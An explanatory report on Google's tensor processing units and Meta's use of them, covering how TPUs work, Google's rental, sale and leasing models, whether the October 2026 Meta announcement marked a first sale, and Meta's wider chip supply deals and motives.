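# Google's TPUs at Meta and the start of Google's chip sales

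## What is a TPU, and how can a company other than Google use one?

A tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of machine learning. Google has run its own services on TPUs since 2015 and has rented them to other companies since 2018, but for most of that time outside customers could use them only through Google's cloud. In 2026 Google began to deliver TPUs to customers' own data centers. That October, it announced that TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips.

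Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and also runs Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other firms. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and builds AI models of its own. Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, sells graphics processing units, or GPUs. Broadcom is a chip company that helps Google develop TPUs.

### The arithmetic inside an AI model

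A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a recipe for combining them with the user's input, mostly by multiplication and addition. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) uses a tiny network with three inputs and two neurons as an example. Each neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. Say the inputs are 2, 1 and 3. If the first neuron has weights 0.5, −1 and 2, it computes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 6. If the second has weights 1, 0 and −1, it computes 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × (−1) = −1. A simple rule, called the activation function, then adjusts each result. A common one turns negative numbers into zero, so after six multiplications this network outputs 6 and 0.

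If we write the weights as a grid W, with one row for each neuron, and call the list of inputs x and the activation function f, the whole calculation is f(Wx). Multiplying a grid of numbers by a list, or by another grid, is called matrix multiplication. Real models stack many such layers, with the output of one as the input to the next, and matrix multiplication is usually most of the computation. Sato and Young counted between 5 million and 100 million weights in each of six networks that Google had in service in 2016. The largest language models now have hundreds of billions, and some have more than a trillion.

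A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. To write each token, the model runs through all its layers once. As a rule of thumb, this takes one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. Pichai (2026), chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's models handled about 22 billion tokens a minute through the interfaces that customers' programs use. Nine months earlier, he had given a figure of 7 billion (Pichai, 2025).

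Training sets a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. During training, the computer feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process. Training a large model takes weeks or months and uses thousands of chips on one job, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Inference consists of many separate requests, and its costs continue for as long as people use the product. A chip can be better at one than at the other, and Google now makes a separate TPU for each.

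### How a TPU differs from a GPU

The main processor in a laptop, the CPU, can run almost any program but does only a few operations at each tick of its clock, while an AI chip does thousands or more. GPUs became the first AI chips largely by accident. Engineers built them to draw video-game graphics, which requires running the same small calculation for every pixel, and that design turned out to suit neural networks as well. But a GPU is still a general parallel processor, and its design has to support graphics and physics simulations as well as AI.

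That generality makes a GPU less efficient at matrix multiplication. As Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains, a GPU's arithmetic units have to fetch their numbers from storage on the chip and write the result back for every calculation. Much of this traffic is unnecessary in a matrix multiplication, which uses the same numbers repeatedly. A TPU instead connects its multipliers in a grid. Each multiplier passes its result directly to the next, and the chip doesn't access memory until the multiplication is finished.

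Google gave up flexibility in return. A TPU cannot run a word processor or handle a bank transaction. Even within scientific computing, Google Cloud advises against TPUs for programs that branch often, need high-precision arithmetic or add custom operations to the training loop. It recommends the chips for large models that spend most of their time on matrix arithmetic and for big ranking and recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on a social network.

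TPUs and GPUs differed more in 2015 than they do today. Nvidia has built units for matrix multiplication into its data-center GPUs since 2017, so both kinds of chip now do this work in dedicated circuits. They still differ in how much of the chip is devoted to other work.

### Why the chip needs software

Researchers almost always write AI models in a framework, a library of ready-made operations such as "multiply these two matrices", and other software translates those operations into a particular chip's instructions. PyTorch, which Meta created, is the most widely used framework. Google has its own, called JAX. PyTorch programs have usually run on top of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. For a TPU, a compiler named XLA translates the operations, and Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* lists compilation by XLA as a requirement for any code that runs on the chip.

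However fast a TPU's arithmetic is, the chip is of little use to a company with years of programs written for PyTorch and Nvidia's GPUs until those programs run well on it. Google developed TPUs alongside JAX and an older Google framework, TensorFlow, while much of the world outside Google settled on PyTorch. Google and Meta have been working to close that gap since 2025 with open-source software described in *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026).

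### From internal project to product

Google considered making a chip for neural networks as early as 2006, but the need became urgent only in 2013. *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, a Google talk on the first TPU, gives the estimate that worried the company. If users spoke to their phones for three minutes a day and Google had only CPUs to process the speech, it would need two to three times as many computers as it had. A team designed, built and installed a chip in 15 months. The engineers' paper, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), reports that Google has used TPUs in its data centers since 2015, although it did not announce them until May 2016.

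The first TPU had 65,536 multipliers in a 256-by-256 grid and ran at 700 million cycles a second, so it could do about 46 trillion multiplications and as many additions each second. It could fit so many multipliers because it worked with 8-bit whole numbers, which take only 256 different values. A network's predictions often stay accurate despite the rounding, which Sato and Young compare to noticing whether rain is light or heavy without counting the drops. They put the chip's performance at 15 to 30 times that of the CPUs and GPUs of the time, and its performance per watt at 30 to 80 times. Google made these measurements on its own programs, against chips that are now about a decade old. They help explain why Google kept developing TPUs, but they don't show how a TPU compares with an Nvidia chip in 2026.

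That first chip only did inference. The second generation could also train models, according to the technical publisher Packt, and in 2018 Google Cloud began renting TPUs to outside customers. By October 2025 Google was on its seventh generation, Ironwood, which is the TPU in the published 2026 comparisons with Nvidia. The eighth generation followed in April 2026 as two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said the 8t has three times Ironwood's processing power and the 8i has 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation.

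### Renting, buying and leasing

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told an investor conference in September 2026 that Google makes money from TPUs in three ways. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google rents them out in its own cloud, sells complete TPU systems for customers' data centers, and supplies them to a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. The venture, now named Crux AI, leases TPU capacity to others.

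| | Renting from Google Cloud | Buying a TPU system | Leasing from a third party such as Crux AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Google | The customer | The third party |
| Who houses them | Google | The customer | The third party |
| Who operates them | Google runs the machines; the customer runs its programs on them | The customer, using Google's system software | The third party, with software and services from Google |
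| How payment works | The customer pays Google for the time it has the chips, often under a longer commitment | The customer pays Google a purchase price | The customer pays the third party over a lease of several years; the third party has bought the chips from Google |

Renting is the oldest arrangement. The customer logs in to a virtual machine, a share of a data center computer that works like a separate computer, with TPUs attached. It can run any code there and gives the chips back when it is done. Most of the TPUs that outsiders use are still rented. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, found that Google was keeping most of its chips for itself or for rental through its cloud. The data centers that house these chips are not necessarily all Google's own. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*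 quotes Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, as saying in July 2026 that Google would use more third-party capacity while it built up its own.

A company that buys TPUs gets a whole system, which Kurian describes in Haranas (2026), *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, as hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking assembled to work together. Alphabet told investors in April 2026 that it would deliver such systems to a select group of customers, and the first ones reached customers' data centers in the second quarter. It also warned that revenue from these sales would vary from quarter to quarter, depending on when the hardware ships. Rental income is much steadier. The other terms are mostly private. Ghoshal notes that Ashkenazi did not describe the commercial arrangements in July, so outsiders cannot tell how much help Google's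 staff give once a system is in the customer's building.

Leasing puts another company between Google and the user. Blackstone and Google announced a joint venture in May 2026, and The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud* reports that Blackstone holds the larger share. The venture provides the data-center space, operations and networking, while Google supplies TPUs, software and services, according to the press release in StorageNewsletter's *Blackstone Announces Joint Venture with Google to Create New TPU Cloud* (2026). Campbell's *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* reports that the venture, Crux, buys the chips and sells the computing.

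Crux buys its TPUs largely with borrowed money. Blackstone committed $5 billion of equity at the start, but by late November Crux also had a $22 billion loan and was asking its banks to raise it to as much as $29 billion. The chips and Crux's customer contracts secure the loan, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (Faisal, 2026). That makes long contracts valuable to Crux. In early December, Meta was negotiating a five-year lease with it, according to *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which also cites Bloomberg. None of the capacity behind the loan was running yet. Crux expects its first 500 megawatts in 2027 (the industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw). Oracle, the software and cloud company, has also agreed to offer TPU systems to its customers.

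The choice among these depends largely on who loses money as the chips age. If the 8i really does 80% more inference per dollar than the previous generation, older TPUs will be worth less once the 8i is easy to get. A company that rents by the hour can leave that loss with Google. A buyer takes the loss itself, but it controls the machines and probably has a lower cost per hour if it can keep them busy for years. With a lease, the chips lose value on Crux's books, but the customer also carries much of the risk because it has committed to paying for five years even if better chips become available.

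The three arrangements differ less in their dependence on Google than the table might suggest, because Google writes the compiler and the system software in every case. Even a company that buys its own TPU systems needs Google for updates and fixes. A report that a company "uses TPUs" could refer to any of the three arrangements, which has caused some confusion about Meta.

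## What happened at Meta in October 2026, and was it Google's first TPU sale?

In October 2026, Google announced that its TPUs were serving AI models at Meta. This was not Google's first TPU sale, since it had delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centers by the end of June and had sold small TPU boards to engineers since 2019. It may not have been a sale at all, because the announcement as reported is equally consistent with Meta owning the TPUs or renting them.

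### What Google announced

The news came out around the PyTorch Conference in San Jose, California, on October 20 and 21. Google released TorchTPU there as open-source software, according to 机器之心's *谷歌开源TorchTPU！TPU成PyTorch原生设备，CUDA最深的护城河开始松动* (2026). TorchTPU lets a PyTorch program treat a TPU as an ordinary device. Google's *TorchTPU*, posted on its developer blog in April, had already described the project's design and the plans for the year.

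The part about Meta came in another post on the developer blog, about inference engines. An inference engine is the program that runs a finished model for many users at once. It groups their requests so that the chip can work on many together, and returns the tokens. Google announced new versions of two popular engines, SGLang and vLLM, built on TorchTPU. Both had run on TPUs before, but only through JAX. On October 22, Shane Downing wrote in Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* that TPUs "now serve AI in production at Meta" through the new version of SGLang.

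HardverFokusz.hu's *A Meta a Google AI-chipjeit használja a PyTorch-hoz* (2026), a short Hungarian news item from two days later, also reports that Meta uses TPUs in production, through SGLang. It doesn't mention a purchase or where the chips are. The item may well rest on the same blog post or on the Tom's Hardware article, so it is weak independent confirmation, though it does suggest how a second reader understood the announcement.

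Engineers say a system is "in production" when it does real work, as opposed to a trial or a benchmark. If Meta runs a model in production on TPUs, then somebody depends on the output, and Meta's engineers trust the chips and the software enough to allow that. A system in production can be any size, from one that answers questions for a few hundred of the company's own employees to one that serves a billion people.

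The claim is probably true, although it comes from Google, which has an interest in naming a famous user. Meta's PyTorch team helped build TorchTPU, and Google had little to gain by inventing a fact that Meta could deny the same day.

That partnership also makes the news easy to misread, because Meta both helps develop the software and uses the chips. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the release on its first day and listed Meta among Google's collaborators, along with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and two startups, Inferact and RadixArk, that develop vLLM and SGLang. A company can help write software for a chip without buying any, and Meta, which created PyTorch, benefits when PyTorch runs on more kinds of hardware. Amazon announced similar PyTorch software for its own Trainium chips in the same week.

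This version of SGLang was very new. On July 30, LMSYS (2026), the research organization on whose blog the SGLang developers publish, posted a notice that RadixArk would release a PyTorch-based version for TPUs later in the year. Developers who wanted to run SGLang on a TPU that summer had to use the JAX version. LMSYS listed nine language-model families that the JAX version supported, including Google's Gemma, China's Qwen and DeepSeek, and xAI's Grok, but none of Meta's. So Meta had probably been using the new version for at most a few months, and perhaps only a few weeks, when Google announced it, although a close partner could have had an early copy.

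### What the headline added

The full headline in Tom's Hardware went further than the article's opening sentence. It put the TPUs "in Meta's data centers", described TPUs as "sold to external customers for the first time", and presented them as a threat to Nvidia's market dominance.

TPUs can be "in production at Meta" without being "in Meta's data centers." A Meta engineer could start a virtual machine in Google Cloud, load a model on the TPUs attached to it and send it live requests from one of Meta's apps. Meta would then be serving that model in production on TPUs, but every chip involved would be in a data center that Google runs. Companies have used rented TPUs like this for years. The headline may still be right that the TPUs are in Meta's data centers, but confirming that would take separate evidence.

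The threat to Nvidia was a common interpretation that week. Wheatley's headline describes Google trying to break a "stranglehold", 机器之心's describes the deepest part of Nvidia's moat starting to loosen, and 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) describes Google and Meta mounting a surprise attack on Nvidia. None of these headlines mentions a sale or a Meta data center.

*What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* (Barrett and Bartoletti, 2026), Google's own review of the month, covers Google Cloud's product releases and then its customer news. Meta appears in the product section, as the partner in open-sourcing TorchTPU. The customer items for October concern AI21, Visko, ZenteiQ, Palo Alto Networks and Oracle. If Google had just made its first TPU sale, to Meta, that list would probably include it. The omission is weak evidence against such a sale, because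 big customers often ask suppliers to keep quiet, but it is consistent with the other evidence that Google presented what happened in October as a software release.

### What the announcement leaves open

Google reportedly identified only a customer, a piece of software and a type of use. Other facts are missing, which readers of the coverage could easily overlook.

The claim includes no chip count. A figure of 8,000 chips circulated that week, but it came from a test of training software. According to 智东西, Google said it had validated training with TorchTPU on as many as 8,000 Ironwood chips. Meta's reported use is inference, which could involve far fewer chips or many more.

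The claim also doesn't identify a model. The mention of SGLang narrows the possibilities somewhat, because people use it mainly to run large language models and related models that handle images or video. Meta also runs very large ranking systems for posts and advertisements, and a statement about SGLang is not evidence that those have moved to TPUs. Simpson lists TorchRec, a PyTorch library for recommendation systems, among the tools that the TorchTPU team has tested with its software, but such a test doesn't show that a live advertising system runs on TPUs.

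Simpson's *Optimizing Muse Spark Open on TPU v7 with SGLang-TorchTPU* (2026), published on the PyTorch blog on November 10, is a better clue. It describes tuning Meta's Muse Spark Open to run on Ironwood with the same engine. Meta may therefore serve the model on TPUs, but the tuning doesn't establish that, because engineers often tune an openly available model for a chip so that other people can run it there. According to HardverFokusz.hu, the developers planned to work next on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which has nothing to do with Meta.

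The price is also missing, as is whether it could be an hourly rate, a multi-year commitment or a purchase. The only information about the sites is the phrase in the headline. The claim also leaves out who owns the chips, which would settle most of the other missing details.

Crux AI is very unlikely to have supplied the chips Meta was using in October, because it expects its first capacity only in 2027. Oracle can also be ruled out, because Barrett and Bartoletti say TPUs will arrive in Oracle's cloud in 2027. The two main remaining possibilities are that Meta rented TPUs from Google Cloud, or that it bought TPU systems and had them running by October. It could also have done both.

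On October 20 Simpson described TorchTPU as already in production, for training as well as inference, at "some of the largest Google Cloud customers". Those customers could be renting TPUs or buying them, because Google Cloud is also the division that sells TPU systems.

### Five years in which Google could have "first" sold a TPU

The word "first" in the headline could refer to several different events, which stretch from 2018 to 2027.

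| Date | Event | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google Cloud starts renting out TPUs | Outside companies can use the chips |
| 2019 | Google starts selling small boards with an Edge TPU | Outsiders can own a TPU |
| 2025 | Smaller cloud companies agree to house TPUs; Broadcom takes orders for TPU racks | Data-center TPUs start to move beyond Google's own buildings, at least on paper |
| April 2026 | Alphabet tells investors that it will sell TPU systems to selected customers | Google publicly commits to selling hardware |
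| April to June 2026 | TPU systems reach customers' data centers | Google's first deliveries of this kind, and its first revenue from them |
| October 2026 | Google announces production use at Meta | Google names Meta as a live user of TPUs through SGLang |
| 2027 | Oracle is due to offer TPUs in its cloud | A large rival cloud rents out TPUs |

Rental is the least like a sale, since the customer never gets the chip, but it let outsiders run Meta's own models on TPUs about six years before the October announcement. In 2020 Google introduced PyTorch/XLA, a clumsier predecessor to TorchTPU for running PyTorch programs on TPUs. Google Cloud published tutorials for four well-known AI models: ResNet-50, Fairseq Transformer, Fairseq RoBERTa and DLRM. The last three came from Facebook, as Meta was then called, and DLRM is a recommendation model of the type that ranks advertisements.

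Google began selling a small TPU, the Edge TPU, in March 2019 under the brand name Coral. A circuit board with the chip on it cost about $150, and a version that plugged into a computer's USB port cost about $75. Anyone could buy one outright. The Edge TPU ran small, already trained models in devices such as cameras and factory sensors. It could do about 4 trillion multiplications and additions a second, less than a twentieth of what Google's first data-center TPU managed. It could not serve a large language model, so it is fair to leave it out of a discussion of data centers. But a headline about TPUs "sold to external customers for the first time" is wrong if taken literally, because Google had started selling the Edge TPU seven years earlier.

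Data-center TPUs began to leave Google's own buildings in 2025. By that September, press reports said Google was arranging for smaller cloud companies to house TPUs. One of them, Fluidstack, was to host some at a site in New York State. A company can host chips without buying them, so these arrangements were weak evidence of who owned the TPUs.

The orders came through Broadcom, which told investors in September 2025 that a customer it would not name had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks (cabinets of chips ready to be wired into a data center). In December it revealed that the customer was the AI company Anthropic, that the racks held Ironwood TPUs, and that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth for late 2026. This is arguably the first large publicly known sale of data-center TPUs, although the seller was Broadcom, not Google.

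Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) write in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that Google was selling TPUs to external customers. They list Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having become TPU customers since then. This supports the view that Meta was some kind of customer, but the list uses the term broadly. It includes Oracle, whose own customers can't use TPUs there until 2027.

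Google made its public commitment in April 2026, when Alphabet told investors that it would deliver TPU systems to selected customers. According to Ghoshal, Pichai said on the same call that the buyers could include AI labs, capital markets firms and users of high-performance computing. In Ghoshal's paraphrase, Google "would consider" selling to them, which is a little more tentative than a promise to deliver. Meta would presumably count as an AI lab, although the list doesn't name it.

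Then, on July 22, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors, "We delivered to customer data centers for the first time in Q2." This is the best evidence on the question. Ashkenazi is responsible for the accounts, a false statement on the call could bring legal trouble, and she specified a delivery to customers' own data centers between April and June. She said this exactly three months before the Tom's Hardware article was published.

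The headline's "for the first time" is wrong as a description of what happened in October, and most readers would take a news headline to be about the week's news. It is a reasonable description of 2026 as a whole, because Google began selling data-center hardware that year after a decade of not doing so.

Barrett and Bartoletti also call Oracle the first hyperscaler (a company that runs cloud data centers at the largest scale) to provide TPUs outside Google Cloud. "Provide" here means that Oracle will be the first company of its size to rent TPUs to others, which is consistent with someone else having received TPUs for their own use a year earlier.

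### Orders, deliveries, revenue and use

Much of the disagreement about dates arises because sources describe different stages of a sale. In a made-up example, a company orders 1,000 racks of TPUs in November 2025, receives 50 in June 2026, finishes installing and testing them in September, and receives the other 950 in 2027. Three people could describe this deal differently and all be correct. A reporter who hears about the contract will write that Google sold TPUs in 2025. An accountant will generally book revenue only as the hardware passes to the buyer, so the accounts for 2026 will show about 5% of the price. An engineer at the company will say that the TPUs went into production in September 2026.

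In July 2026 Ashkenazi said Alphabet had begun to recognize a small amount of revenue from TPU orders and expected to recognize more in 2027. So by that summer Alphabet had taken orders, delivered some TPUs, and recorded a little of the revenue. The October announcement is evidence that Meta was using TPUs, but it doesn't show when, or whether, Meta ordered any of its own.

Ashkenazi did not name the customers who received the second-quarter deliveries. Meta could have been one of them, since systems that arrived in May or June could have been serving a model by October, and a supplier would probably prioritize such a large buyer. But as Ghoshal pointed out at the time, the customers could have been large enterprises, governments, national AI projects or other cloud providers. Anthropic was also waiting for many racks, though it is unclear whether Alphabet would count racks sold by Broadcom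 among its own deliveries.

The October announcement did not mark Google's first TPU sale, however Meta got its chips. If Meta was one of the customers in the second quarter, Google first sold to it months before October, and the announcement only revealed that the chips were in use. If Meta received its systems later, in the summer or fall, other customers came first. If Meta was renting the chips, the arrangement was not a sale.

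## Why does Meta want Google's chips, and how many is it getting?

Meta probably wants TPUs mainly because it needs more computing power than it can build or buy elsewhere in time. The number it uses today is not public. The largest deal of known size is a lease from Crux AI, which was still under negotiation in early December 2026. It would cover roughly 350,000 chips if they are Ironwoods.

### From talks to leases

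Meta was a large Google Cloud customer before TPUs were in the news. In August 2025 it agreed to a six-year cloud contract worth more than $10 billion, according to a Reuters report that Faisal cites. It is unclear whether that contract included any TPUs.

That November, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was discussing spending billions of dollars on Google's TPUs for its own data centers from 2027 and renting some from Google Cloud as early as 2026. Reuters' *Meta in talks to spend billions on Google's chips, The Information reports* (2025) attributes this to people involved in the talks. After the report, Nvidia's shares were down about 4% in premarket trading, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

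The first reported deal was a rental. On February 26, 2026, The Information reported that Meta had signed a multi-year deal, worth billions of dollars, to rent TPUs for developing new AI models. Reuters' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips, The Information reports* (2026) says that the report relied on one person involved in the talks and that both companies declined to comment. Arámburo's *Meta to Spend Billions to Rent Google AI Chips* adds that Meta was still discussing buying TPUs for its own data centers, for 2027 at the earliest, but that the status of those talks was unknown.

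Faisal, citing Bloomberg, dates a multibillion-dollar TPU rental through Google Cloud to April. So does 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026). This could be a second contract or another outlet's report of the February one. The descriptions are so similar that adding the two deals together could count the same chips twice.

Meta's TPUs were most likely in Google Cloud in October, when Google announced that they were serving models in production, although Tom's Hardware said in a headline that they were in Meta's data centers. The TPU contracts Meta had reportedly signed by then were rentals, and the reports about a purchase gave 2027 as the earliest date. Meta could still have bought some without any reporter finding out.

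On December 2, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to two more deals, each possibly worth tens of billions of dollars. One is a lease of about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux, three-quarters of what Crux plans to rent out in 2027. The other is with Google Cloud. Faisal writes that the Crux lease would run five years, but 财联社 mentions a five-year TPU lease in its paragraph on Google Cloud, so the term of the second deal is uncertain. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the terms of both deals could still change. Meta, Google and Blackstone declined to comment, and Crux did not reply.

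| Date of report | Arrangement | Reported size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Six-year Google Cloud contract | More than $10 billion | Signed, according to Reuters; TPU share unknown |
| November 2025 | Purchase of TPUs for Meta's data centers from 2027 | Billions of dollars | In talks, according to unnamed people; outcome unknown |
| February 2026 | Multi-year TPU rental | Billions of dollars | Signed, according to one unnamed person |
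| April 2026 | Multi-year TPU rental through Google Cloud | Billions of dollars | Signed, according to Bloomberg; possibly the February deal |
| October 2026 | TPUs in production at Meta | Not given | Google announced it |
| December 2026 | Lease from Crux AI | About 375 megawatts; tens of billions of dollars | Under negotiation, according to unnamed people |
| December 2026 | Further Google Cloud deal | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Under negotiation, according to unnamed people |

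The October production use is the only item here that one of the companies has announced. The rest could well be true, since several well-sourced outlets have reported similar information for a year, but the dollar figures are rough and the December deals may never be signed.

### How many chips 375 megawatts would power

We convert megawatts into a number of chips by dividing the total power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by host computers and networking.

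When Google introduced Ironwood in April 2025, it said that a full pod, the largest group of Ironwood chips it links together, has 9,216 chips and uses nearly 10 megawatts. That is about 1,085 watts per chip. At that rate, 375 megawatts would run about 346,000 chips.

Anthropic's TPU deal provides a rough check on Google's figure. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the deal as access to 1 million TPUs, and Anthropic said when announcing it that the deal would bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. If the million chips and the gigawatt refer to the same hardware, each chip needs somewhat more than 1,000 watts, which is consistent with Google's figure.

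The answer changes a lot with the assumption:

| Assumed power per chip | Chips in 375 megawatts |
|---|---|
| 800 watts | 469,000 |
| 1,085 watts (from Google's pod figure) | 346,000 |
| 1,500 watts | 250,000 |
| 2,000 watts | 188,000 |

The estimate would also be lower if the 375 megawatts is the power for the whole site, because some of it would go to cooling and electrical losses. If these add 20% to what the machines draw, only 312.5 megawatts reaches the machines, and the estimate falls from 346,000 chips to 288,000. Crux's first capacity will arrive in 2027, so Meta might get eighth-generation chips instead of Ironwoods. If those need more power, Meta would get fewer chips, but each would do more work.

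The price is even vaguer. "Tens of billions" normally means at least $20 billion. For 346,000 chips over five years, $20 billion is about $58,000 per chip, or $1.32 per chip per hour if the chips are available around the clock. At $40 billion, both figures would double.

### Meta's other suppliers

The Crux lease is large by most companies' standards but would be a small part of Meta's supply. Wang (2026), in *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts*, reports that Meta expects to have 14 gigawatts of computing in 2027. The lease would be about 2.7% of that. If the separate Google Cloud deal supplied the same amount, the two together would be a little over 5%.

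Meta's contract with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, covers 16 times the power capacity of the Crux lease. Meta will install 6 gigawatts of AMD equipment over five years, starting in the second half of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, valued the contract at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt. Reuters gives a total of up to $60 billion, which works out at about $10 billion per gigawatt. The Crux lease would cost at least $53 billion per gigawatt if it is worth $20 billion, but that price also covers the building and running the machines, so the two figures are not comparable.

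Nvidia also remains a major supplier. Arámburo reports that in February 2026, the same month as the TPU rental, Meta signed a deal to buy Nvidia's current and future AI chips. According to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*, Meta planned to buy millions of GPUs from Nvidia and AMD together.

Meta gets more Nvidia chips by renting them from neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, one of the largest, agreed in April to supply $21 billion of computing through 2032, partly on Nvidia's Rubin systems. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026) puts CoreWeave's contracts with Meta at $35 billion in all. Meta also committed up to $27 billion over five years to Nebius, a Dutch company with a strategic partnership with Nvidia. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure*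 (2026) divides this into $12 billion of dedicated capacity from early 2027 and as much as $15 billion of capacity that Nebius is building for other customers. In June, unnamed people told Bloomberg that Meta would get about 1.6 gigawatts from the data center developer Crusoe, at sites in Texas and Missouri. Bloomberg's *Meta Strikes New AI Computing Deals With Data Center Firm Crusoe* (2026) doesn't specify which chips those sites will use.

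Meta also designs its own AI chips, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). In April 2026 it expanded its partnership with Broadcom, with a commitment to more than 1 gigawatt of these chips, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026). Broadcom also works on TPUs, so a problem at Broadcom could affect both chips.

The next MTIA chip is called Iris. In July, Reuters saw an internal Meta memo that said production would start in September. The memo mentioned no major problems in six weeks of testing, according to APA's *Meta startet Produktion von neuem KI-Chip im September* (2026). Meta declined to comment. The memo is good evidence that Iris was on track in the summer, but it came two months before the planned start, so it doesn't show that production began on time.

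### What Meta has said, and what others infer

Meta declined to comment on the February and December reports, so the best guide to its motives is what its executives have said about computing in general. They don't mention TPUs in any of the statements below.

Statements by Meta's executives support the idea of a shortage of computing power. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company continued to "invest aggressively in infrastructure to meet the demand." The finance chief, Susan Li, said infrastructure costs had grown partly because of spending on other companies' clouds. Three months earlier, according to Belcourt, a site that publishes notes on companies' results, Li said that "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs." According to the same notes, Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion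 that quarter because of multiyear cloud deals and infrastructure agreements.

Availability might explain why Meta would choose TPUs in particular, which a general shortage of computing doesn't. Faisal reports that construction delays are holding back new data centers across the United States and that CoreWeave has sold most of its capacity through 2027. Crux had 500 megawatts to rent out for 2027. A company that needs chips that year has limited choice about who designed them.

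Meta has considered selling computing power itself, which complicates this explanation. It seems odd to lease chips from one company while planning to rent out chips to another. 财联社 reports that the idea of selling made investors worry about a glut earlier in the year, until Zuckerberg publicly denied having a surplus. SemiAnalysis names Meta and Oracle as the only two companies left that could really profit from this new market.

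Meta can lease Google's chips, use the computing it needs and rent out the rest. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta was getting many offers for its computing "at a significant premium over what we paid for it." If other companies will pay more than Meta did, computing is scarce across the industry, and ordering too much is less risky than ordering too little. Meta will lose money if computing prices fall before the leases end and it has to sublet the chips for less than it pays.

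Leasing also helps Meta's cash flow, because a five-year lease spreads out the cost while a purchase takes most of it up front. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending was $31.1 billion, and its free cash flow, the money left after that spending, was only $784 million. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capital spending in the third quarter was nearly double that of a year earlier. Meta has not said that it leased to save cash; this is an inference from its accounts. It was not forced to lease, since it had $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June.

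Meta may plausibly also want to lower the cost of inference, but there is less evidence for this. It has a lot of inference to pay for. About 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps each day, and Li said in July that a language model now processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram. In October, Zuckerberg set a goal of making Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, use computing ten times as efficiently within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

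Changing chips could provide only a small part of that tenfold gain. Even Google claims less than a twofold gain in performance per dollar for the TPU 8i, so most of the improvement would have to come from better models and software. The Information also described the February rental as a deal for developing new models, which suggests training more than inference. Lower inference costs could still help explain why Meta later started using TPUs in production, if the chips are in fact cheaper for its models.

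The explanation that Meta wants bargaining power with Nvidia comes mostly from outsiders. SiliconANGLE called the February deal important for Meta "as it looks to diversify its AI hardware away from Nvidia," and *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Iris as part of the same push. Diversifying could protect Meta if Nvidia can't deliver, and it might get Meta a better price from Nvidia.

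Meta can get the second benefit without buying many TPUs, as long as Nvidia believes that it could buy them. That gives Meta a reason to help write software that runs PyTorch on TPUs, even if it expects to keep most of its work on GPUs. The timing also fits, since the TPU talks became public about three months before Meta signed its Nvidia deal. But the price Nvidia charged, which would settle the matter, is private. And 6 gigawatts of AMD equipment was probably a stronger signal to Nvidia that Meta had an alternative than a TPU rental was.

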